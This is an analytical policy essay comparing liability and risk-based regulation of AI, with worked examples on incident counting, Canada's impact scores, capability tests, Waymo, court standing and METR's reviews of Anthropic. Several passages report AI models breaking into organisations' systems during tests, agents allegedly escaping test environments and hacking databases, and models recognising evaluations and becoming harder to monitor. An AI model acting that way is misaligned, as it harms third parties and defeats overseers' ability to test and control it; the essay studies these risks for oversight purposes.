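Other federal proposals would combine liability and regulation in different ways. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block dangerous models, while overriding state AI laws. Victims would gain little from that duty if only officials could enforce it, and they could be worse off if the override covered state claims for damages. Representative Trahan's two proposals would separate regulation from liability more clearly. Her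 FRONTIER Act would regulate advanced models before harm occurs, and her CLAIM draft would make it easier to sue afterwards.

Immunity can be a reasonable bargain if victims get something in return. By the mid-1980s, one American maker of the whooping cough vaccine estimated that its possible liability was 200 times its annual sales from the vaccine, and other manufacturers had left the market. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, that pays for certain vaccine injuries without proof of fault. It also protected manufacturers from most lawsuits over vaccine design, though their vaccines still need federal approval. The Illinois bill would have given AI developers similar protection without creating a fund or requiring approval.

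## What each approach leads people to measure

Harm-based rules lead people to count claims, injuries and incidents, while risk-based rules lead them to make predictions, recorded as scores, test results and written assessments. A product can do well on one measure and badly on the other. After a year in use, the pharmacy agent might have caused three recorded overdoses despite a reassuring assessment, or have no recorded incidents despite an alarming test result.

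### Counting incidents

People who want to count AI incidents first have to agree on what an incident is. Perset and Aranda set out the OECD definitions in order of increasing severity.

| OECD category | Definition in brief | Example with the pharmacy agent |
|---|---|---|
| Serious AI hazard | Could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster | A pharmacist notices a tenfold dose and cancels it |
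| AI incident | Leads directly or indirectly to harm | A patient takes a slightly wrong dose and feels sick for a day |
| Serious AI incident | Leads to death, serious injury or other serious harm | A patient takes the tenfold dose and spends a week in hospital |
| AI disaster | A serious incident that disrupts a community and may exceed its ability to cope | Wrong doses across a region fill its hospitals |

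The definitions leave open how many incidents to count. A "series of events" can be a single incident, so one researcher could record system A's 1,000 yearly losses from bank transfers as 1,000 incidents and another as one. Perset and Aranda also accept that small incidents can add up to a serious one, and that each country may decide what "serious" means. Totals from two countries or two databases may therefore not be comparable.

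Legal reporting duties are narrower. The EU AI Act usually requires a serious incident with a high-risk system to be reported within 15 days, but the deadline is 10 days if somebody has died and 2 days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. Because the high-risk rules have been postponed, few of these reports will arrive before 2028.

The three state laws on frontier AI cover far fewer events, because most of the incidents they list require a death or injury. California shortens its usual deadline for reporting to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary of the reports every year from 2027.

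The cancelled prescription is a serious hazard under the OECD's definitions, but none of these laws would require the developer to report it. That is unfortunate, because a few such reports could reveal a decimal-point error before any patient took the pills.

### What incident databases leave out

Several public databases cover a wider range of events, including the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. All three rely heavily on news reports. Journalists are more likely to write about a famous chatbot than a bank's back-office software, and more likely to cover a suicide than a rejected loan. If newspapers published twice as many stories about chatbots, recorded incidents could rise sharply even if the chatbots had become safer.

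Many harms never reach a journalist. Even car crashes that cause injuries often go unrecorded. Waymo, the driverless taxi company, cites an estimate by American road safety regulators that 32 percent of these crashes are never reported to the police. Most applicants rejected by a biased hiring program, unlike people in a crash, don't even know they were harmed.

An incident count also depends on how thoroughly people look for incidents, so a company that never searches could report zero and look safer than one that does. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems, after searching about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some tests with internet access, and that the company found a fourth break-in among them in August. Anthropic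 then scanned about 481 million records, had its model Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious.

Most databases also lack the number of times people used a system, without which nobody can calculate a rate. Suppose two pharmacy agents cause overdoses:

- Agent 1: 6 overdoses in 2 million prescriptions, or 3 per million
- Agent 2: 3 overdoses in 200,000 prescriptions, or 15 per million

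Agent 1 has twice as many recorded incidents as Agent 2, but Agent 2 is five times as dangerous per prescription. The developers probably know how many prescriptions their agents have handled, but a database built from news stories usually doesn't include that number.

Severity ratings are unreliable too. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that editors of the AI Incident Database often rated the same incident differently because they had incomplete information. Incident databases are good evidence that a kind of harm can happen, but weak evidence of how common it is or whether it is increasing.

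### Canada's risk score

Canada's federal government uses one of the most detailed scoring systems for predicting the effects of AI. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers programs that make or support administrative decisions. The government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* describes these as decisions that could affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. Before a department launches such a program, it must complete an impact assessment and publish the results.

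The assessment is a questionnaire. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains the May 2026 version, in which 65 questions about risk produce a "raw impact score" of up to 169 points. Another 41 questions, about consultation and safeguards, produce a mitigation score of up to 77. If a department gets at least 80 percent of the mitigation points, it deducts 15 percent from its raw impact score, and otherwise it deducts nothing.

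Suppose a Canadian department wants to use the hiring program to screen applicants, and its staff give these answers:

| Section | Points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 12 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 11 | 15 |
| Type of decision | 2 | 8 |
| Impact on people | 30 | 52 |
| Data | 32 | 55 |
| Raw impact score | 96 | 169 |

The result depends on the mitigation score:

- With 61 of the 77 mitigation points (79 percent), the department deducts nothing. Its score is 96 out of 169, or 57 percent.
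- With 62 points (81 percent), it deducts 15 percent. Its score is 81.6 out of 169, or 48 percent.

The percentage determines the program's impact level, which in turn determines the department's duties. The Government of Canada (2025) requires peer review from Level II upwards. Other duties that depend on the level include human involvement and senior approval, according to a summary by the law firm Osler.

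| Level | Score | Peer review | Who makes the final decision | Top-level approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little or no impact | 0–25% | None | The program may | None |
| II: moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | The program may | None |
| III: high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person | The department's top official |
| IV: very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

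Staff training, documentation and backup plans also depend on the level. At every level, departments must test their programs, monitor the results and give people a way to challenge decisions.

In the example, one mitigation point decides whether a person has to make the final decision about each applicant. A department at 61 points therefore has a reason to add one more safeguard. The safeguard could be useful, but it would probably not make the program so much safer that applicants no longer needed a human decision. A deduction that grew gradually with the mitigation score would avoid this jump.

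The instructions also tell staff who don't know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. Suppose the department in the example has only 61 mitigation points, and its staff can't answer some questions about data that would have added 12 risk points. Its score would fall from 96 to 84, just under 50 percent, which is Level II. The department would have lighter duties because it knew less about its program. Choosing the highest score for unknown answers would be safer and would give staff a reason to find the answers.

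The questionnaire adds up points for features that tend to make a program dangerous, so a score of 57 percent doesn't mean a 57 percent chance of harming somebody. Risk in the AI Act's sense combines probability with severity, and the two measures can give very different results. The questionnaire's section on people's health, rights and livelihoods is worth at most 52 points, or 31 percent of the total, which is slightly less than the section on data. A program with the worst possible effects but no points elsewhere would therefore only reach Level II.

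Still, the score has advantages over an unstructured judgement, because every department has to consider the same dangers and anyone can read the published results. Its main weakness is that the weights may be wrong, and a department can follow the instructions perfectly without discovering this.

### Ranking harms from incident data

Vei and colleagues try to set priorities from known incidents instead of a developer's answers. They used 816 annotations that experts made in March and April 2024 on cases in the AIAAIC Repository. Each annotation records the type of harm, the group affected, and whether the harm was actual or only potential, so even this dataset contains some predictions.

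The researchers doubted that anyone could give exact numbers for the severity of such different harms, so they ranked nine affected groups from least severe (1) to most severe (9). Artists ranked 1, workers 5, users 6 and the general public 9. Each type of harm then got a score between 0 and 1, which is higher when the harm falls mostly on groups with high ranks. With nine groups, the score is calculated by subtracting 0.5 from the average rank and dividing the result by 9.

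Suppose a type of harm has ten annotations, eight about the general public and two about users:

- Average rank: (8 × 9 + 2 × 6) ÷ 10 = 8.4
- Score: (8.4 − 0.5) ÷ 9 = 0.88

If the ranking were reversed, the general public would have rank 1 and users rank 4, and the same ten annotations would score only 0.12.

The researchers calculated how far each real score could move if somebody ranked the groups differently.

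| Type of harm | Score | Lowest and highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| Political and economic | 0.85 | 0.13–0.86 |
| Physical | 0.73 | 0.13–0.86 |
| Psychological | 0.73 | 0.19–0.80 |
| Human rights and civil liberties | 0.67 | 0.21–0.78 |
| Autonomy | 0.53 | 0.19–0.80 |
| Financial and business | 0.51 | 0.35–0.67 |

Vei and colleagues conclude that political and physical harms need the most urgent attention. They consider this result robust because the order of the harms hardly changed when they randomly swapped up to five pairs of neighbouring groups. But this is a mild test, and the wide ranges in the table show that people who disagree more deeply about whose harm matters most could reach the opposite conclusion from the same incidents.

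Attaching severity to the group and not to the injury creates a bigger problem. Under the study's ranking, a chatbot that drives an illustrator to suicide counts as less severe than a fake video that mildly misleads the public. The researchers stress that the ranking is only an illustration and that users can choose another, but any ranking of groups has this problem. Averaging the ranks also treats each step between groups as equally large, which is the kind of assumption the researchers wanted to avoid.

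The method corrects one error of simple counting, which is to treat the most frequent harms as the worst. Human rights harms had the most annotations in the dataset, with 40 about vulnerable groups and 39 about users, but that alone doesn't make them the most severe. Someone still has to judge severity, so a political choice can be hidden in a numerical ranking based on past harm as easily as in the risk assessments that Kaminski criticises.

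### What a capability test measures

For frontier models, most of the evidence about catastrophic risk comes from tests of what a model can do. The *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, presents the institute's results as a picture of what frontier systems "can and cannot currently do".

The probability of harm also depends on how many people try to misuse the model and whether its safeguards stop them. Suppose a model completes a certain cyberattack in 40 of 100 tests. The expected number of successful attacks in a year is the number of attempts, times the share that get past the safeguards, times 0.4.

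- 5 attempts, of which 1 percent get past: 5 × 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.02 attacks a year
- 500 attempts, of which 10 percent get past: 500 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 20 attacks a year

The test result is the same in both cases, but the second model is 1,000 times as dangerous. A very low result can still be reassuring, because the number of attempts hardly matters if a model really can't carry out the attack. A high result shows only that the danger depends on other things, which are harder to measure.

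Developers therefore have to combine test results with claims about behaviour and safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models probably lack strong covert abilities, that the expected harm from their known misalignment (aims or behaviour the company didn't intend) is low, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the remaining danger. METR, an outside evaluation group, broadly agreed that the risk was low but found the argument for this inadequate.

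It is honest to describe a probability with a word such as "low" when nobody has a good estimate, but readers can interpret the word very differently. If one reader takes "low" to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in 10,000, the first would calculate an expected loss of $10 billion from a possible $1 trillion disaster, and the second would calculate $100 million.

Test results are even harder to interpret when models recognise that they are being tested. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. In 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

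A model can suspect a test and still behave normally, so the 96 percent figure doesn't show how far off the results are. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic has published little about how such suspicions change what the model does. This effect is worth measuring because it could go in either direction. A model that behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested will look safer than it is, but one that thinks its targets are imaginary may attack them more freely than it would attack real ones. In all four of Anthropic's break-ins, Claude had been falsely told that it was in a simulation without internet access.

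### Waymo's crash record and California's ban

A count of injury crashes and a judgement about risk supported opposite conclusions about Waymo in 2026. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June and found that its cars were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Yet on 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety".

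Three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame on 5 November, and another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The company says there were no injuries or collisions. But similar incidents had already led to restrictions in May, and *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes the department's complaint about "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite Waymo's corrective actions.

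Waymo's record is unusually good evidence for AI incident data because it includes the number of miles driven. The company reports that through March 2026 its cars had 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.91 for human drivers. The human figure is adjusted upward for the 32 percent of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.66, and Waymo's would still be 73 percent lower. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent* (2026) describes an independent study that also found far fewer crashes for Waymo, 1.28 per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers.

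But California couldn't use the record to answer the question it faced. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on city streets, and its human figures exclude freeways. The software also changes constantly, as the MIT researcher Bryan Reimer pointed out to Sataua, so many of the recorded miles were driven with earlier versions.

The absence of injuries in the construction closure is weak evidence of safety too. Even if each such entry independently had a one in four chance of injuring a worker, there would be a 42 percent chance (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75) that three entries injured no one. Under a rule that required harm, the department would have had to wait until someone was hurt. It was reasonable to act on the near misses, more so because the ban was limited. It left the cars on city streets and will end when Waymo can show that they handle construction zones and emergency vehicles safely.

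Some passengers will now take the freeway in a car with a human driver. If Waymo's cars are also much safer than human drivers on freeways overall, the ban could still cause more injuries than it prevents. To find out, researchers would need crash rates for Waymo's cars and human drivers on the same freeways.

### Checking predictions against events

Incident counts tend to be too low, but they can also exaggerate the danger of popular or famous products. An official who has to predict a product's risk may underestimate it and let a dangerous product through, and the mistake may stay hidden until somebody gets hurt. The official may also overestimate the risk and keep a useful product from people. That mistake may never come to light, since nobody can observe how a banned product would have performed.

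Later events can expose some of these errors if the predictions are specific enough. Suppose the providers of 200 hiring programs each estimate a 5 percent chance of a serious incident in the coming year. If they are right, about 10 programs should have one. If 30 do, the providers were far too optimistic. If only 2 report one, either the providers were too pessimistic or many incidents went unreported, and inspectors would have to check which.

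Canada's impact levels don't include a probability, but officials could compare how often people successfully challenge decisions at each level. If Level III programs produced no more bad decisions than Level II programs, though, the scoring could be wrong, or the stricter duties at Level III could be working.

Frontier developers' predictions are much harder to check, because there are few models and none has caused a catastrophe. Near misses are more common and could show officials whether developers' safeguards work as well as promised. A duty to report near misses should also require developers to state how many runs they searched, since four break-ins in 481 million records is a very different finding from four in a few thousand.

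## Who can challenge a finding of harm or risk

Many of the figures used to judge AI systems come from the organisations that run them. For example, Anthropic searched its own records for break-ins, and a Canadian department scores its own hiring program. Anyone who thinks such a figure is wrong needs a way to dispute it, and people who have already been harmed usually have more ways to do so than people who are only at risk.

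### Two disputes from start to finish

The pharmacy patient who took ten times her dose can sue the developer herself. Her lawyer files a complaint, which the developer will probably ask the judge to dismiss. If the judge refuses, she can demand the agent's logs, earlier reports of wrong doses and any emails about them, and her lawyer can question the engineers under oath. Each side then hires experts. If they don't settle, a jury hears the evidence and decides, and the loser can appeal. In Europe, the new product liability rules give claimants a narrower right to documents.

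A woman rejected by the hiring program is in a much weaker position to dispute its risk assessment. The provider judged the program's bias acceptable before she applied, and nobody outside the company had to check that judgement. Under the EU's AI Act, an official may ask for the file later, but she has no general right to read it or to question its author. The provider can go to court to fight any changes the official orders, while she may never hear about it if the official accepts the assessment.

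| | Claim for an injury | Dispute over a risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The injured person | Usually an official |
| Who sees the company's documents | Both sides, often under a confidentiality order | The company, officials and sometimes an auditor |
| Who decides | A judge or jury | The company, then an official who may never look |
| Who can appeal | Either side | Mainly the company |

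The official may not be independent either. Under Canada's lapsed AIDA, the minister who promoted the AI industry would also have enforced the law.

### Standing in American federal courts

A federal court in the United States will hear a claim only from someone with standing, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy. *TransUnion v. Ramirez* shows how hard it is to meet this test with only a risk of harm.

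In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in Dublin, California. The dealer ran a credit check, saw a warning from the credit bureau TransUnion that his name might match one on the government's list of terrorists and drug traffickers, and refused to sell to him. Ramirez sued TransUnion on behalf of himself and everyone else with a similar false alert, a class of 8,185 people. A jury awarded them more than $60 million, which an appeals court cut to about $40 million.

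In 2021 the Supreme Court divided the class by five votes to four:

- **1,853 people had standing to claim damages**, because TransUnion had sent their reports to businesses.
- **6,332 people did not**, because there was no evidence that TransUnion had sent their reports to anyone during the seven months in question.

The majority compared the alerts in the second group's files to a defamatory letter that its author leaves in a desk drawer. This group argued that TransUnion might have sent the alerts at any time. The Court answered that a risk of future harm can't by itself support a claim for damages. The group needed to show that the harm had occurred or that the risk had caused a separate injury, and they had shown neither. The Court left open whether distress about a risk could be enough, but these class members hadn't shown they knew about the alerts.

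The rule is less strict for injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something. A person at risk can seek one if the risk is "sufficiently imminent and substantial". So a court could order a company to correct a dangerous system without awarding anything to the people the system endangered.

At the appeals court's rate of about $4,900 each, the ruling cut TransUnion's damages from $40 million for the whole class to $9 million for the 1,853. Justice Elena Kagan objected in dissent that there was nothing speculative about a credit agency selling credit reports. Her argument was stronger on the facts, because TransUnion had sent out 23 percent of the files in seven months. If each remaining file had the same chance of being sent out in every later seven-month period, about 73 percent of all the files would have gone out within three years.

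Federal courts haven't settled how large a risk must be to justify an injunction or a challenge to a regulation. In 2006 the appeals court in Washington, DC, let an environmental group challenge a rule on an ozone-destroying pesticide. An expert had estimated that the rule would give each person a 1 in 200,000 lifetime chance of skin cancer, so two to four of the group's nearly 500,000 members would probably get it.

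A year later the same court was more sceptical when Public Citizen, a consumer group, argued that a weak rule on tyre pressure warnings would cause more crashes. Judge Brett Kavanaugh, who later wrote the *TransUnion* opinion, said that claimants must show both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm, and Public Citizen lost in 2008.

Counting expected victims, as the court did in the pesticide case, can give a high number even for a catastrophe that a judge could easily call too remote. Suppose system B's disaster, which has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year, would injure all 500,000 members of a group. The expected number of injured members is five a year, more than the pesticide would have harmed in a lifetime, but there is a 99.999 percent chance that nobody gets hurt in any given year.

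### What outsiders can do under the AI Act

The AI Act lets many more people complain. Any person or organisation with grounds to think that somebody has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces it. A campaign group could do so about the hiring program without finding a rejected applicant.

But the authority only has to take the complaint into account. The AI Act gives the complainant no right to a decision, whereas under the GDPR, a person can go to court if a data protection authority ignores a complaint for three months. The omission is serious because an overworked authority could fail to act on a good complaint.

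The AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that rely on high-risk AI systems. The right covers most of the systems in Annex III. It applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that made the decision must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right will probably have little effect before December 2027 because the Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules.

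For a rejected applicant, the explanation might be that the program gave her 61 points, that the employer interviewed nobody below 70, and that most of the points she lost were for a career break. This would help her decide whether to bring a discrimination claim. But she wouldn't learn how the program scored other women, so she still couldn't tell whether it was biased.

EU data protection law already gives people a right to an explanation of fully automated decisions, though enforcing it can be slow. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated check rated her credit too poor. In February 2025, after years of litigation, the EU's Court of Justice held that she could demand an intelligible explanation of how the credit agency had used her data, and that a formula alone wasn't enough. If the agency claimed the details were trade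 secrets, it had to show them to the data protection authority or court, which would decide what she could see.

Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, have more useful powers under the AI Act. They can obtain the documents that the Act requires for a high-risk system if they need them for their work. If they can't tell from the documents whether somebody has violated a right, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test. An equality body could therefore compare the scores of all the men and women who applied, which no single applicant can do.

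Consumer groups approved under a separate EU directive can also take companies to court over breaches of the AI Act that harm consumers. That should help chatbot users more than job applicants, who aren't acting as consumers. For general-purpose models, a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a danger, but only the Commission can act on it.

### Who can enforce the state frontier laws

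In California, New York and Illinois, the state attorney general enforces the main duties in the frontier laws. None of the three laws lets members of the public sue a developer for breaking those duties. If a university researcher discovered that a developer had skipped a safety test promised in its framework, she could tell the attorney general, who would not have to act.

California gives outsiders a slightly larger role. Its Office of Emergency Services must provide a way for both developers and the public to report critical safety incidents. Employees who work on the risk of such incidents can sue if their company punishes them for reporting a catastrophic danger. These employees are also the most likely to know about such a danger, because developers may redact trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish.

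Leaving enforcement to one official prevents many weak lawsuits but makes enforcement depend on that official's budget and politics. In California, private claimants may still be able to sue under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which forbids "unlawful" and "unfair" business practices. Courts have let them use it against breaches of statutes that they couldn't enforce directly. The frontier law lets only the attorney general seek civil penalties, so a court would have to decide whether private claimants could still seek an injunction under the UCL.

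### The lawsuit to stop frontier AI

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under the UCL, seeking to halt frontier AI development (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). The claimants are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI.

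The advocacy groups suing large AI companies want a court order, not damages. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that they asked the San Francisco Superior Court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. The halt would last until the companies can address the risks, according to Slashdot's *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models* (2026).

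Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the nonprofits call five practices unlawful in their complaint. These include building artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems develop better AI systems. As of 13 November, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins its case with things AI agents have already done. It alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July and that the company didn't notice for days. It also alleges that agents got into an Australian government healthcare database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and tried to hack a university's digital library.

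The rest of the evidence is about risk, and much of it comes from the defendants. The complaint quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly". It also cites a document Anthropic filed two days earlier for its planned share offering, which warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A claimant normally has to hire experts to prove a risk, and the defendant hires others to deny it, but here the companies would have to persuade a judge not to believe statements by their own chief executives.

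This is clever, but Amodei's figure is a personal guess about the future of AI in general. It doesn't show how much danger Anthropic's next model would add, or how much danger a court order against five companies would remove if other companies carried on.

Filing in a state court avoids the *TransUnion* test, because the federal rules on standing don't bind state judges. But the UCL requires a private claimant to have lost money or property because of the practice. In 2023 California's Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this requirement if it diverted staff time or money to respond to a practice that threatened its existing mission, as long as it didn't spend them on the lawsuit. The four groups could try to show that they did this. They wouldn't have to prove that AI had injured any of their members.

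They will probably find it harder to show that the companies are breaking a law. No California statute forbids a company from training a more capable model. The break-ins may have been illegal, but an order against hacking would be much narrower than an order against new models. California judges can also decline UCL cases that would require them to make complex economic policy, and a case that asks them to freeze an industry worth trillions of dollars could easily qualify.

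The case could matter even if it doesn't end in a freeze. If the judge lets it proceed, the claimants could demand the companies' internal risk assessments and question the people who wrote them.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The most thorough outside reviews of frontier developers currently depend on the developers' permission. On 20 October 2026, the evaluation group METR published its assessment of the part of Anthropic's August risk report that covers misaligned models in high-stakes settings.

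*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on the internal version of the report, so the reviewers could examine Anthropic's reasoning but not investigate the underlying data. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

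The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misalignment low as of July 2026. They thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Their agreement is therefore less reassuring, because models keep getting more capable. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

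METR had found similar problems in Anthropic's February report, in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used the models, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed only because other evidence had since shown that the model couldn't do the work.

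An opponent's expert might expose mistakes like these in court, but METR could look for them only because Anthropic let it.

METR has since had much better access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR spent more than eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment.

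With this access, METR could question a finding that affects how cautious Anthropic has to be. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Outsiders can't easily check METR's work, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate reason, but the redactions mean the public now has to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

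Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom governments place in banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisor.

Gyges is right that METR lacks authority. His suggestion that the arrangement looks like an attempt to avoid oversight is less convincing, because METR published sharp criticism in October while Anthropic still had a full veto. But METR had also agreed that the risk was low, and nobody knows what Anthropic would do if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to release.

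### Is harm really easier to contest?

Supporters of liability point out that injured people can enforce it themselves, without waiting for an official to act or a company to give permission. This is a real advantage for a mother who has the messages her son exchanged with a chatbot before he died, but it is worth much less to many other people.

Suppose the pharmacy patient can claim $90,000 and has a 60 percent chance of winning. Her lawyer must advance $50,000 for experts and gets that money back, plus a third of the damages, only if she wins.

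- Expected fee: 60% × $30,000 = $18,000
- Expected loss on experts: 40% × $50,000 = $20,000

A sensible lawyer would turn her down, even though she will probably win. If she had died and her family could claim $3 million, the expected fee would be $600,000 and many lawyers would want the case. A complaint under the AI Act is a better option for smaller harms because it doesn't require a lawyer, though it provides no compensation.

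Going to court doesn't always overcome secrecy either. In 2013 a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison, citing a computer program's prediction that he was likely to reoffend. The program's maker treated its method as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor the judge could see how the program had weighed the facts. The state's Supreme Court still upheld the sentence in 2016. Teachers in Houston did better in 2017, when a federal judge let them challenge secret software that rated their work. The school district then settled and agreed not to use unverifiable scores to dismiss them.

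Even when a company hands over its documents, a confidentiality order often stops the claimant from sharing them, and a settlement can keep them secret permanently, so the next victim has to gather the evidence again.

Many American companies' terms of service require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and forbid class actions. In September 2025 a mother told the US Senate that Character.AI had tried to force her family into arbitration over harm to her son. She said the company relied on terms he had accepted at 15, which limited its liability to $100.

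An arbitration clause usually binds only people who agreed to it. The pharmacy patient has no contract with the developer, so she could probably still sue the developer. Customers of the bank that uses system A to approve transfers may well have agreed to arbitrate. They also most need a class action, because many of them have similar losses and could share the cost of an expert. EU law gives consumers more protection against such clauses.

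None of these procedures helps people who don't know that anything has happened to them. Ramirez found out about his alert because a car dealer told him, but the people whose reports stayed in TransUnion's files had no such warning. American lenders must give rejected applicants their reasons, so applicants at least know whom to ask, but employers usually don't have to give reasons.

The same ignorance weakens risk-based laws that rely on complaints. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish independent bias audits. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined 391 employers and found audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but outsiders can't tell because the law gives employers so much discretion over whether it covers them.

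The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but a state audit published in December 2025 found that the city had received only two complaints in about two years. City officials had also reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of noncompliance. The state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

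## How each approach handles unlikely catastrophes

System B has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss. Suppose its developer could pay at most $100 billion before going bankrupt. A court could award the victims the full trillion, but they would collect only a tenth of it.

- Expected loss to society: 1/100,000 × $1 trillion = $10 million a year
- Expected liability: 1/100,000 × $100 billion = $1 million a year

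A company that can't pay the damages a court could award is judgment-proof, and liability deters it too little. Suppose a developer with $100 billion in assets has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. A safeguard that costs $3 million a year and halves that chance prevents $5 million a year in expected losses, but it reduces the developer's own expected losses by only $500,000 a year. A developer that cares only about money will leave it out. Another safeguard might reduce the damage from $1 trillion to $200 billion. That would be worth $8 million a year to society but nothing to the developer, which would go bankrupt either way.

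Losses on this scale do happen. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates of $125 billion for Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the coronavirus pandemic's cost to the United States. If a disaster destroyed the courts or killed everyone who could sue, the developer would pay nothing.

### Why stricter liability doesn't help

Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability can give worse incentives than negligence when a company faces bankruptcy. He imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets, a possible catastrophe costing $200 billion, and three levels of safety spending. The last two columns of the table add the expected harm to the cost of precautions. For the developer, the harm is capped at $5 billion, the value of its assets.

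| Precautions | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Total for society | Total for the developer under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

Society needs the comprehensive precautions, but under strict liability the developer would choose the basic ones. Under negligence, the developer owes nothing if it takes reasonable care. If courts treat the advanced precautions as reasonable, it will spend $50 million on them to avoid a total cost of $60 million, which is an improvement over strict liability. But if courts demand the comprehensive precautions, the developer will again choose the basic ones, because meeting the standard costs $200 million and ignoring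 it costs only $60 million. Ramakrishnan accepts that the problem remains severe under negligence.

Liability can even make a company more reckless after a first disaster. A developer that expects a lawsuit to bankrupt it has little left to lose, so it may rush out a riskier model in the hope of earning enough to survive. Ramakrishnan calls this a "gamble for resurrection".

He suggests that legislatures consider making directors personally liable for a catastrophe if their company had not hired independent evaluators. For system B, a director with $50 million would face an expected loss of only $500 a year. The threat could still work, because many people fear ruin more than this arithmetic implies, and hiring evaluators is an easy way to avoid the liability.

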